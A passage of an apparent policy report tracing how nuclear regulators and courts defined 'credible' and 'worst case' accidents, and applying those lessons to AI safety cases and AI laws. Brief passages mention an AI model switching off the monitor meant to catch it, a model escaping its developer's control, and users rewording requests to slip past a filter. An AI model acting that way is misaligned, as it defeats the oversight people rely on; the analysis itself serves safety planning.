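1. All the noble gases in the fuel, half the halogens (the chemical group that includes iodine) and 1% of the solids escape into the containment building. Together they make up about 15% of the reactor's radioactivity.
2. Half of the escaped iodine sticks to surfaces in the building, and the other half stays in the air.
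3. The building leaks 0.1% of its contents per day for as long as the iodine remains dangerous.
4. Around the reactor is an exclusion area. A person who stands at its edge for the first two hours must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine. A rem is a unit of radiation dose.
5. Around the exclusion area is a zone with few residents. The same dose limits apply at its outer edge, but for the whole time that the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
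6. The nearest population center must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge.

These assumptions are pessimistic about the fuel but optimistic about the building. They put a quarter of the reactor's iodine in the air inside and have the building leak one part in 12,000 of it in two hours, so about one part in 48,000 of the reactor's iodine gets out, ignoring radioactive decay. If the building split open and released all the airborne iodine at once, the neighbors would be exposed to 12,000 times as much. DiNunno and colleagues did not count the effect of water sprays and filters, which they thought could reduce the iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. Like EPA three decades later, the AEC relied on a passive barrier but did not count active ones.

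The dose limits had a weaker basis. The 25 rem limit matched the dose that radiation workers could receive once in a lifetime, in an emergency, without it counting toward their exposure record. DiNunno and colleagues described both limits as reference values for comparing sites and cautioned that neither was an acceptable dose for the public. Parillo, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, calls the 300 rem limit "somewhat arbitrary". The radiation standards of the time would have suggested 150. The AEC also wanted distances that agreed with its existing practice, so it probably chose the limits at least partly to fit sites it had already approved.

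### Objections to relying on one accident

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961) collects the replies to the draft rule. Most organizations that replied welcomed some kind of guide, but several disliked the accident the draft was based on.

The Atomic Energy Research Project at the University of Michigan Law School doubted that anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" as precisely as the AEC seemed to expect. It wanted applicants to list every type of accident that was credible for their kind of reactor. Applicants could also identify the worst one, but the project thought the AEC should not base its decision "solely on the worst accident". For test reactors at least, it thought that less severe but more likely accidents mattered more.

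Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by contrast, defended the focus on the worst credible accident. It argued that if a plant protects the public in that accident, the focus is justified by definition. But it also noted that buildings for waste and used fuel stood outside the containment, and that accidents there would be smaller but much more likely. Because they were more likely, Oak Ridge proposed a stricter limit for them. A neighbor should receive no more than 0.3 rem to the whole body, about one-eightieth of the limit for the reactor.

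The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, made the more basic complaint that the worst credible accident depends on a reactor's type and safety features, so a single accident for every reactor is hypothetical. The complaint was fair, because the AEC had in effect prescribed a worst case and called it credible. The forum wanted the AEC to judge each plant on its own worst credible accident, much as European regulators later did with chemical plants. Atomics International, a reactor builder, suggested reversing the calculation. The AEC would first work out how large a release each site could tolerate, and the designer would then have to keep the release from every credible accident below that limit.

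The draft also included an aim from the advisory committee's letter that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not cause a catastrophic number of deaths. Oak Ridge protested that designers could not plan for an unspecified accident. Philip Sporn of American Electric Power argued that the guide would be of little use if officials could add an undefined margin for events that the experts did not believe in. The AEC dropped the sentence from the final rule but kept the extra distance to population centers, and gave as one reason that worse accidents were conceivable, though highly improbable. The rule thus offered some protection against an "incredible" accident without requiring anyone to analyze one.

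### When the containment stopped being a separate safeguard

In 1964 Congress asked for an update of WASH-740, and the results were worse because reactors had become larger. The new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put that figure in context, the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of such an accident. There was so little operating data that the firm could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. In a country with 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff found both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

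In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realized that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. For large reactors, it cast doubt on the siting rule, which assumed that the fuel would melt but the containment would hold.

Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containment buildings and more varied safety systems. General Electric preferred to add enough backups to the emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. A task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge endorsed the industry's solution, which would make a meltdown "not credible". The AEC's drafts of its general design criteria reflect the change. In 1965 they required the containment to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling, but by 1967 they required only a "substantial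 margin". The Atomic Industrial Forum, an American trade group, said that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, saw that defenders of reactor safety could no longer say that even the worst accident would do no harm outside the reactor building. They now had to say that a disastrous accident was possible but too improbable to worry about, and they had no reliable estimate of the probability.

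AI developers can make the same mistake. In a safety case, they might assume that a model misbehaves and rely on monitoring software to catch it. That argument fails if the misbehavior could include switching off the monitor.

### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed in 1967 to drop the boundary between credible and incredible accidents. He considered it arbitrary to regulate reactors by a fixed list of design basis accidents. With such a list, an accident just inside the boundary can determine the whole design, while an almost equally likely one just outside it gets no attention. Farmer wanted engineers to consider the full range of accidents and ask whether each was rare enough for its size.

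He measured size by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released, in curies, a unit of radioactivity. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, give the slope of his limit line as −1.5 on a graph with logarithmic scales. Written as a formula:

F = k × C^(−1.5)

F is the highest permitted frequency, C is the size of the release, and k sets how strict the line is overall. If the release is ten times larger, the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32.

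Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator permits a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years. The rest of the line follows:

| Release | Permitted with Farmer's slope of −1.5 | Average release per year on his line | Permitted with a slope of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 curies | Once in 1,000 years | 1 curie | Once in 1,000 years |
| 10,000 curies | Once in 32,000 years | 0.3 curies | Once in 10,000 years |
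| 100,000 curies | Once in a million years | 0.1 curies | Once in 100,000 years |

An engineer who expects an accident to release 10,000 curies once in 50,000 years can accept it, because it lies below the line. If the estimate is once in 20,000 years, the accident lies above the line, and the engineer has to make it less likely or reduce the release.

With a slope of −1, accidents of every size could contribute equally to the average release. Farmer made the line steeper because he believed the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers, some of which he co-wrote, again used a slope of −1. Farmer also proposed an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. He expected only a few accidents at any reactor to lie close to the line, and these to cause most of the deaths.

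Farmer's line does not account for how many people live near the reactor. A release of 10,000 curies counts the same in a desert as in a suburb, so an analyst needs a separate calculation for each site. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that conformed to the line and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

Users have also disagreed about what to plot. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) distinguish between limit lines for single accident sequences, for probability densities, and for cumulative curves, which give the chance of a release of at least a certain size. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warns that people sometimes mistake a Farmer-type boundary for a probability density. The choice affects the verdict because several accidents that each pass individually may fail when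 added together.

### Numbers that nobody could check

Farmer's method needs a frequency for every accident, but estimates could differ widely, as a dispute that began in 1969 showed. Reactors are supposed to shut down automatically after minor disturbances, such as the loss of the water supply to the boiler. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, asked what would happen if the shutdown failed. Such disturbances occurred about once a year at each plant, and he estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 reactors in operation, a reactor could fail to shut down after a disturbance every year.

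General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Epler had included common-cause failures, in which a single problem, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, can disable several backups at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

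During the dispute, the AEC's staff wrote down a numerical safety goal for the first time, though only informally. Under this goal, the chance of a major accident should be no more than one in a million per year, and the chance of any single scenario no more than one in 10 million, which allows for ten scenarios at the limit. The lower limit was impossible to verify, because even with 1,000 reactors running, an event that rare would occur about once in 10,000 years.

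Two proposals from the 1970s were more honest ways to deal with this problem than setting a lower frequency limit. In 1978 a Canadian working group suggested limiting the credit that analysts could give safety systems. Analysts would have to assume that a shutdown system failed at least one time in 1,000, however reliable they believed it to be. General Electric could not have reached its figure under that rule. In Britain, J. H. Bowen argued against setting lower frequency limits for catastrophic accidents because a company would struggle to show that it met them. He preferred to keep a moderate limit and demand much stronger proof, at roughly 99% confidence.

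### WASH-1400

By the early 1970s the AEC needed better reasons for ignoring severe accidents. It left the worst, called Class 9, out of its environmental reviews because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million. The newly founded EPA wanted evidence for that judgment. In 1973, officials on the White House's environmental council relayed the EPA's view that if the AEC considered these accidents incredible, "they should tell the world why they think so". Opponents of nuclear power were also demanding the unpublished update of WASH-740.

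The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to estimate both the probability and the consequences of a major accident. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted the work on consequences, and the industry asked why anyone should study the consequences of accidents that turned out to be very rare. That argument is weak because the estimate of rarity may be wrong.

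The study, WASH-1400, cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts. Its main innovation was to combine two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to valves, pumps, power supplies and people. The analyst uses the fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch, then adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in disaster. The bow-tie diagrams that European chemical engineers draw have much the same structure.

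In May 1973, before he had done much of this work, Rasmussen told the commissioners that a core-melt accident with serious health effects had a probability of about one in a million. The August 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher, but predicted low consequences. It found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the large pipe rupture that the AEC had been using as its basis for licensing reactors. This suggests that the Michigan project had been right to distrust a decision based on one worst accident.

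The final report of 1975 drew fierce criticism. Wellock lists incomplete data, flawed calculations, too little peer review and unsound comparisons of risk. The executive summary compared the risk from reactors with the risk from airplanes, although airlines have long accident records and Rasmussen's figures were highly uncertain. In 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support. The study's reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident, which involved weaknesses that Rasmussen's team had identified. Its ranking of the causes of accidents proved more useful than its estimate of total risk, and engineers now regard it as the founding work of probabilistic risk assessment.

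### What "credible" means today

Modern regulators keep a list of design basis accidents and use frequencies to help decide what goes on it. In Britain, the design basis generally includes plant faults that could start an accident and are expected at least once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards expected at least once in 10,000 years. Designers also analyze selected events beyond the design basis, using more realistic assumptions. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards, designers should also "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause a large or early release of radioactivity. They can do this by making the accident physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely, though the definition sets no number for "extremely unlikely".

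The US dose limit has become looser in one respect. In 1996 the NRC replaced the separate limits for the body and the thyroid with a combined limit of 25 rem for new reactors. The combined limit gives the thyroid a small weight, so the thyroid alone can receive well over 300 rem. Parillo points out that new reactors therefore face a less restrictive limit than the earliest ones did. In 2019 he asked the NRC to offer plants a voluntary limit of 10 rem.

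Specialists still disagree about what "credible" means. Hill (2019) reports that members of a British working party on criticality, the danger of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, ranked eight terms from most to least probable, including "unlikely", "incredible" and "not credible". Their 23 votes on "not credible" put it in seven of the eight positions. Numerical definitions varied from site to site, ranging from less than once in 100,000 years to less than once in 10 million.

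The published limits also apply to different things:

| Limit | Frequency | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AEC staff's informal goal | One in a million per year | All major accidents at a reactor |
| AEC staff's informal goal | One in 10 million per year | A single scenario |
| British design basis | One in 100,000 per year | A fault that starts an accident |
| British design basis | One in 10,000 per year | A natural hazard |
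| British specialists on "not credible" | One in 100,000 to one in 10 million per year | Depends on the site |

The British figure of one in 100,000 refers to the first fault. Several safety systems may have to fail after that before anyone gets hurt, so the figure is not necessarily laxer than the AEC's one in 10 million.

Some engineers have judged credibility without using numbers. Critchley (1984), in *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events*, reports that nuclear engineers usually called an accident sequence "credible" if it could run to completion, however unlikely it was. They called a failure "incredible" if it required a mechanism that nobody could reasonably believe existed. Critchley preferred inspection and engineering judgment to calculated frequencies. He thought such frequencies were illusory for a unique catastrophe because it does not belong to any stable series of events.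 His argument is strongest for a new technology and weaker for pipe leaks and pump failures, which happen often enough for engineers to measure their frequency.

### The word as an excuse

Companies can label an accident "non credible" instead of analysing it. British regulations of 1984 required chemical companies to submit safety reports on their most dangerous sites. According to Welsh's *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports*, the Health and Safety Executive found that companies in the first batch often left out severe, improbable accidents as "non credible" without giving any justification. Many also assumed that automatic shutdown systems and operators would always respond correctly, which made the remaining accidents look shorter and smaller.

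The omissions did practical harm because the emergency plans and the information for local residents depended on the same list of accidents. Welsh doesn't say how many reports were faulty, but most later reports were satisfactory. He adds that many companies had done substantial analysis, sometimes with full risk calculations, and left it out of the report. Missing reasons are therefore weak evidence that a company never had any, but an inspector can't check reasons that aren't in the report.

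*Black Swans and Meteors* (2017) makes the general argument against the word "credible". A worst case ignores likelihood, and a "worst credible case" leaves unclear how likely an event must be, so each team that studies a plant has to decide what "credible" means. If it means conceivable, the team should include a meteor strike, yet hardly anyone would blame it for leaving one out. People who dismiss the meteor are relying on an unstated probability.

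The same paper also defends the term "worst credible case". Analysts can estimate how often meteors, earthquakes, tornadoes and airplane crashes hit a given site, and once they agree on a cut-off, the term becomes precise and useful. A team can then spend its time on the accidents above the cut-off. *Developing Credible Scenarios for a PHA*, a talk for people who carry out process hazard analyses, likewise treats credible consequences as something a team must work out and document. This defense is convincing for hazards with long records, but much less so for an accident like the failed reactor shutdown, where the estimates differed by a factor of billions.

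### Setting a limit that others can check

A defensible credibility limit needs either a number or a stated standard of evidence. A number works for events that people have counted, such as floods and leaking hoses. AI developers have no comparable record for most catastrophic scenarios, so they will usually need a standard of evidence. For example, the standard could be that a developer excludes a scenario only if it can name a step that the model or its user could not complete, show the tests that support this, and say what result would make it include the scenario again. Calling a scenario implausible without this evidence would not be enough, just as it was not enough for the chemical companies.

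Whoever sets the limit also has to specify what it applies to. If each accident scenario has a probability of one in 10 million per year, ten of them give a reactor a total of one in a million, and 1,000 such reactors give a country a total of one in 1,000. An AI developer has to choose whether to count per conversation, per model or per year. A failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about once a day in a service that handles a billion conversations a day. The developer should also group different routes to the same harm and compare their combined probability with the limit.

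Finally, someone has to be accountable for the choice. The AEC promoted the same reactors whose accidents it assessed, General Electric calculated the reliability of its own equipment, and chemical companies decided for themselves which disasters to leave out. AI developers are in a similar position when they set the thresholds for models they want to sell. The safety case should name the person or body that set the limit, give their reasons, and identify who outside the company can overrule them.

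## Meeting the legal test: "worst case", "reasonable worst case" and "reasonably foreseeable"

Lawmakers and officials sometimes choose a test for engineers, who may never agree on what "credible" means. American environmental law has used "worst case" and "reasonably foreseeable". British emergency planners use "reasonable worst case", and recent AI laws combine foreseeability with a minimum amount of harm. Assessors can end up with different lists of scenarios depending on which wording they follow.

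### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Sometimes an agency doesn't know what the effects will be. A federal appeals court held in 1973 that ignorance was no excuse for skipping the statement, and regulations of 1978 told agencies what to do instead. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986), the White House office that issued them, gives the original text in the notice that replaced it. An agency had to take these steps:

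1. It disclosed that information was missing.
2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice and the cost was not exorbitant, it obtained the information.
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to find out, it weighed the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it went ahead, it included a worst-case analysis and indicated how probable or improbable the worst case was.

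The 1978 rule applied only where important facts were missing, unlike EPA's worst case for chemical plants. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, described these circumstances as rare but important. The record does not show why the council chose a worst case, but the council apparently wanted to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight.

By 1983 agencies and companies were asking for changes. The council first proposed applying the rule only to harms above a threshold of probability. Critics objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely catastrophes, and the council withdrew the idea in 1984.

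The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) then proposed to abolish the worst-case requirement. It objected mainly that an analyst can always make a scenario worse by adding another misfortune. A chemical plant's worst case is limited by the contents of its tank, but the 1978 rule set no such limit. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told the council that the rule had no visible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, so it was unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

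The council's main example was a 1984 case in which a court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write a worst case that assumed weedkillers in federal forests caused cancer. The bureau objected that this would be guesswork, because no credible data showed that the weedkillers could cause cancer at any dose. The example is weaker than the council made it sound, because a lack of data may mean that a chemical is safe or that nobody has studied it properly, and the rule existed for cases where an agency could not tell which.

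The council received 184 comments on its proposal, 81 of them from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Most favored a change. One commenter suggested that agencies were resisting worst-case analysis because they did not want to admit the harm their favorite projects might do. The council replied that such analysis was possible but flawed, and that the new rule would give reluctant agencies no escape.

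### Evidence in place of the worst case

Under the 1986 rule, an agency that could not obtain the missing information had to say so, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. The duty covered "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which the council defined to include even low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason", a doctrine that courts use to keep the duty within common sense.

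This credibility limit is based on evidence and sets no minimum frequency. A dam failure that might happen once in a million years qualifies if engineers can explain how the dam would fail, while a likelier-sounding disaster is excluded if nobody can support it with evidence. Agencies also had to report responsible opposing views, so they could not rely only on scientists who agreed with them.

The council declined to prescribe a method such as risk assessment, because one method would not suit every project and might soon be out of date. It also made the statement of probability optional, although commenters had asked to keep it. An agency could therefore describe a catastrophe in detail without saying whether it might happen once a decade or once in a million years.

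The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept ordering worst-case analyses even after the council removed the requirement. According to *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989), the court held that the duty came from NEPA itself. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a planned ski resort in a national forest.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit and held that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. It said that earlier cases had only required agencies to describe environmental effects despite substantial uncertainty. The Court deferred to the 1986 rule even though the 1978 rule it replaced was "in some respects more demanding". It accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's view that worst cases distorted decisions by giving too much weight to highly speculative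 harms. But it said the 1978 rule might well have been a permissible reading of the law too, so the case does not show that a regulator is wrong to prescribe a worst case.

### The dispute over terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace wanted the NRC to study what would happen if terrorists attacked a planned storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that the group was asking for a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was not the right place to discuss security secrets.

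In 2006 the Ninth Circuit rejected all four. On the first, it pointed out that the NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review against the same attacks the agency called remote and speculative. This is some evidence but not conclusive, since an agency can sensibly guard against an attack without believing that one more license makes it more likely. The stronger point was that the group had given reasons why the store would attract terrorists, and the NRC had dismissed them without answering them.

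On the second, the judges held that an assessor doesn't need a numerical probability. The NRC could still examine likely methods of attack, the weapons, the site's weak points and the resulting radioactive releases, as it already did when planning security.

The court's answer on the worst case is the most useful to anyone writing a safety case. The NRC had treated "unlikely" and "worst case" as the same thing. The judges turned to the council's 1981 guidance, which used the example of a power plant whose cooling system might suck in an unknown number of young fish. In that example, the agency had to consider the loss of the whole fishery, but also a range of likelier and less drastic outcomes. A worst case therefore depends on how bad an outcome is compared with others, as well as how rare it is. The group had asked for the range of effects that a successful attack would probably have, and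 an effect such as a small release can be improbable without being the worst case.

The judges said that secrecy might justify changing the procedure, for example by withholding parts of the study, but that it did not excuse the NRC from doing the study.

The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, when New Jersey made a similar argument about an airborne attack on the Oyster Creek reactor. The court found the effects too speculative and remote to count as a result of renewing the plant's license, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports. The same attack scenario was therefore required in California but optional in New Jersey.

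The Californian group won the argument but didn't get the outcome it wanted. The NRC produced a supplementary assessment, the group challenged that too, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), a case about a Navy site in downtown San Diego, the same court accepted the Navy's conclusion that a possible terrorist attack would have no significant environmental impact. An agency that has a duty to consider a scenario must write something about it, but is still free to conclude that it doesn't matter.

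### What is left of the American rule

The 1986 wording is no longer in force. President Trump revoked the executive order on which the Council on Environmental Quality had based its authority, and the council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in February 2025. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on January 8. Between those two dates, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" in NEPA cases.

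The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" still applies because Congress wrote it into the Act in 2023, but agencies now have a different definition. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* (September 2025) defines it as likely enough that "a person of ordinary prudence" would take it into account. Under the template, agencies should generally ignore effects at the end of a long causal chain, and its definition of effects excludes those that a third party would have to initiate. The template is not binding (National Law Review, *CEQ Issues NEPA Implementation Guidance for Federal Agencies*, 2025).

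| | 1978 rule | 1986 rule | 2025 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| If information stays missing | Write a worst case and indicate its probability | Summarize the credible evidence and evaluate the effects | State that the information is lacking |
| Unlikely catastrophes | Included | Included if credible scientific evidence supports them | Included if a prudent person would consider them |
| Deliberate attacks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; courts disagreed | Left out, if a third party must start them |

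The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its own rules to match. Its July 2026 proposal, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, would limit most reviews to effects that the agency has legal power to address, chiefly radiological ones. That limit alone would not remove terrorism from reviews, because the harm from an attack on a reactor is radiological, but the template's exclusion of third parties probably would if the NRC adopted it. Several state attorneys general want the NRC to withdraw the proposal, and the comments published by the California Attorney General argue that "effects" must cover every reasonably foreseeable impact of a license.

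The legal position on severe accidents is firmer. In July 2026 another appeals court upheld the NRC's approach to renewing reactor licenses. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the judges were satisfied that the agency had studied both the likelihood and the consequences of severe accidents.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

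British officials use a compromise between the worst case and the likely case. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies that could strike the UK. For each risk, the responsible department works with experts to describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after discarding highly unlikely variations. They score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, using measures such as deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services. They then score its likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. To score the likelihood of an attack, they judge the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

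Officials use likelihood twice in this method, first informally to decide which variations to discard, and again to score what remains. If a department makes its flood scenario slightly less severe, the scenario usually becomes more likely, so a risk's position on the national chart depends partly on how severe the department chose to make it.

The method failed its largest test, Covid-19. Before the outbreak, the government's reasonable worst case for a pandemic was a new strain of influenza that made half the population ill and killed 2.5% of those who fell ill, which is more than 800,000 people in a country of about 66 million. A separate scenario covered other new infectious diseases, which officials expected to cause only a few hundred deaths. Covid-19 was a coronavirus, so it fell under this second scenario, but it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

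The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticized planners for relying on a single scenario, for concentrating on coping with the consequences of a pandemic instead of preventing its spread, and for paying too little attention to vulnerable people and to how one emergency can set off another. The Inquiry recommended moving from single reasonable worst cases to a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

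The planners were pessimistic enough, since their influenza scenario was several times deadlier than the real pandemic. But they assumed that a plan for the deadliest disease would also work for a less deadly one. French regulators had made the same assumption about chemical accidents before the explosion in Toulouse. Influenza spreads too quickly for mass testing or long quarantines to help much, so a plan for it would make little use of them, but they matter a great deal against a coronavirus.

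In its January 2025 response, the government agreed that planners should consider more scenarios and promised a national pandemic exercise. It kept the reasonable worst case, which the 2025 edition of the register still uses. Using a single scenario is defensible as long as it serves only to compare risks. Hospitals and local councils need several scenarios, because they have to know what to do when the disease behaves differently from the one planned for.

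### Scenario duties in AI law

The European Union comes closest to telling AI developers to write scenarios. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

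Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" and uses them as the basis for "state-of-the-art" risk modeling. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result, with a safety margin, against acceptance criteria it has set and justified in advance. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

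The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for these scenarios and doesn't define "appropriate", so a company could satisfy the wording with one scenario for each risk, as Britain did with influenza. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its officials will have to decide how many scenarios are enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from a definition of harm. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk". This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

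- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer has to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to existing sources. The law does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", and the legislators did not add, as the council did in 1986, that unlikely catastrophes count. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

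New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version covered harm to 100 or more people and would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The 2026 amendments dropped the ban and brought the definitions close to California's, including the threshold of 50 people. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

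### One attack under seven wordings

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model in winter to attack the computers that control a city's electricity. The model finds the security flaws and writes the attack software, but the gang chooses the target and directs every stage. The blackout kills 60 people and causes $400 million in damage. In the developer's tests, the model has managed every step except one, and nobody is known to have used it this way.

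NEPA does not govern a private company's release of a model, and the British register is a tool for government planners, so applying those two here tests only their wording.

| Wording | Must the assessor cover the attack? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA, 1978 | Yes, along with worse blackouts | Nobody knows whether the model can complete the last step |
| NEPA, 1986 | Probably | Test results and earlier attacks on power grids are credible evidence |
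| NEPA template, 2025 | No | A third party has to start the attack |
| UK reasonable worst case | Probably, in one version | Officials must find it plausible |
| EU Code | Yes | Cyberattacks are on the list of four risks |
| California SB 53 | No | People direct the attack |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | The same as in California |

Small changes to the story reverse some of these answers. If the gang gives the model a goal and leaves it alone, the attack meets California's definition, provided the risk is foreseeable and material. If only 30 people are killed or seriously hurt, the attack falls outside that definition again, while the EU Code still applies. If the gang had instead used the model's expert help to make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, California's law would cover it even with a person in charge throughout. The blackout does the same harm whoever gives the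 orders, so the distinction is a poor measure of danger. Legislators may have wanted to avoid making developers answer for every crime that involves software. As models such as OpenAI's Astra need less guidance, more cyberattacks will probably fall within the law anyway.

The 2025 template's definition leaves out harm that third parties initiate. Nearly every misuse scenario for AI begins with a user who decides to do harm, so a developer who borrowed that definition could leave almost all of them out of the safety case without looking at any evidence. The 1986 wording is a better basis for an AI rule. It would keep the blackout in, because the tests and earlier attacks support it, and it would let the developer leave out a collapse of every power grid on the continent until somebody could explain how the model would cause one. But a developer who runs few tests will have little evidence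 to report, so the rule would also need the older duty to obtain missing information whenever the cost is not exorbitant.

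## Specifying the attacker

An intelligence service, a criminal gang or a lone student could each try to black out a city with the help of an AI model, and a developer would need different safeguards against each. Anyone writing a misuse scenario therefore has to describe the attacker as well as the harm. American nuclear regulators have done this since the 1970s by writing a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's security must withstand.

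### Why accident frequencies do not carry over

Engineers can predict how often valves will leak at a new plant by counting leaks at existing ones, because valves don't respond to the safeguards around them. Attackers can respond by studying a site, picking its weakest point, or going elsewhere if the site looks too difficult.

Suppose a building has three entrances. Guards miss 1% of intruders at two of them and 20% at the third. The chance that an intruder gets in depends on how intruders choose:

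Random choice: P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Informed choice: P = the largest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

Here p is the chance of getting through an entrance and w is the share of intruders who use it. If intruders spread themselves evenly across the entrances, about 7% get in. If they have watched the building, they all use the third entrance and 20% get in. Improving the first two entrances would not lower that 20%.

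The absence of past attacks is also weak evidence that future attacks are unlikely. Safeguards may have deterred attackers, in which case the record is no longer a reliable basis for prediction once the developer removes them.

People who misuse AI models can also keep trying. If a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, a user who rewords the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success, assuming each attempt is independent. If the developer bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 1%, unless the user opens new accounts. Real attempts are not independent, because a user can learn from each refusal and share a wording that works. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor predictor of how often a determined attacker will succeed.

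Past attacks are better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they will strike, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses them mainly as evidence of capability.

### From intelligence to a specification

The NRC has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979, one for sabotage and another for the theft of nuclear material. Under the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), sites must prepare for attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to target, may have inside help, and can arrive by land or water in one group or several. The rule also added cyberattacks. The public version describes attackers only in general terms. The NRC keeps their number and exact weapons in restricted documents, which it can update without rewriting the rule.

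GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC turns intelligence into a specification:

1. Threat analysts read intelligence and police reports on attacks around the world and note what the attackers were able to do.
2. They drop any capability that is already in the specification or that a foreign army would be more likely to have than a terrorist group.
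3. For each remaining capability, they ask what kind of group used it, how often, whether the country was stable or at war, how easy the equipment is to buy, and how well guarded the target was.
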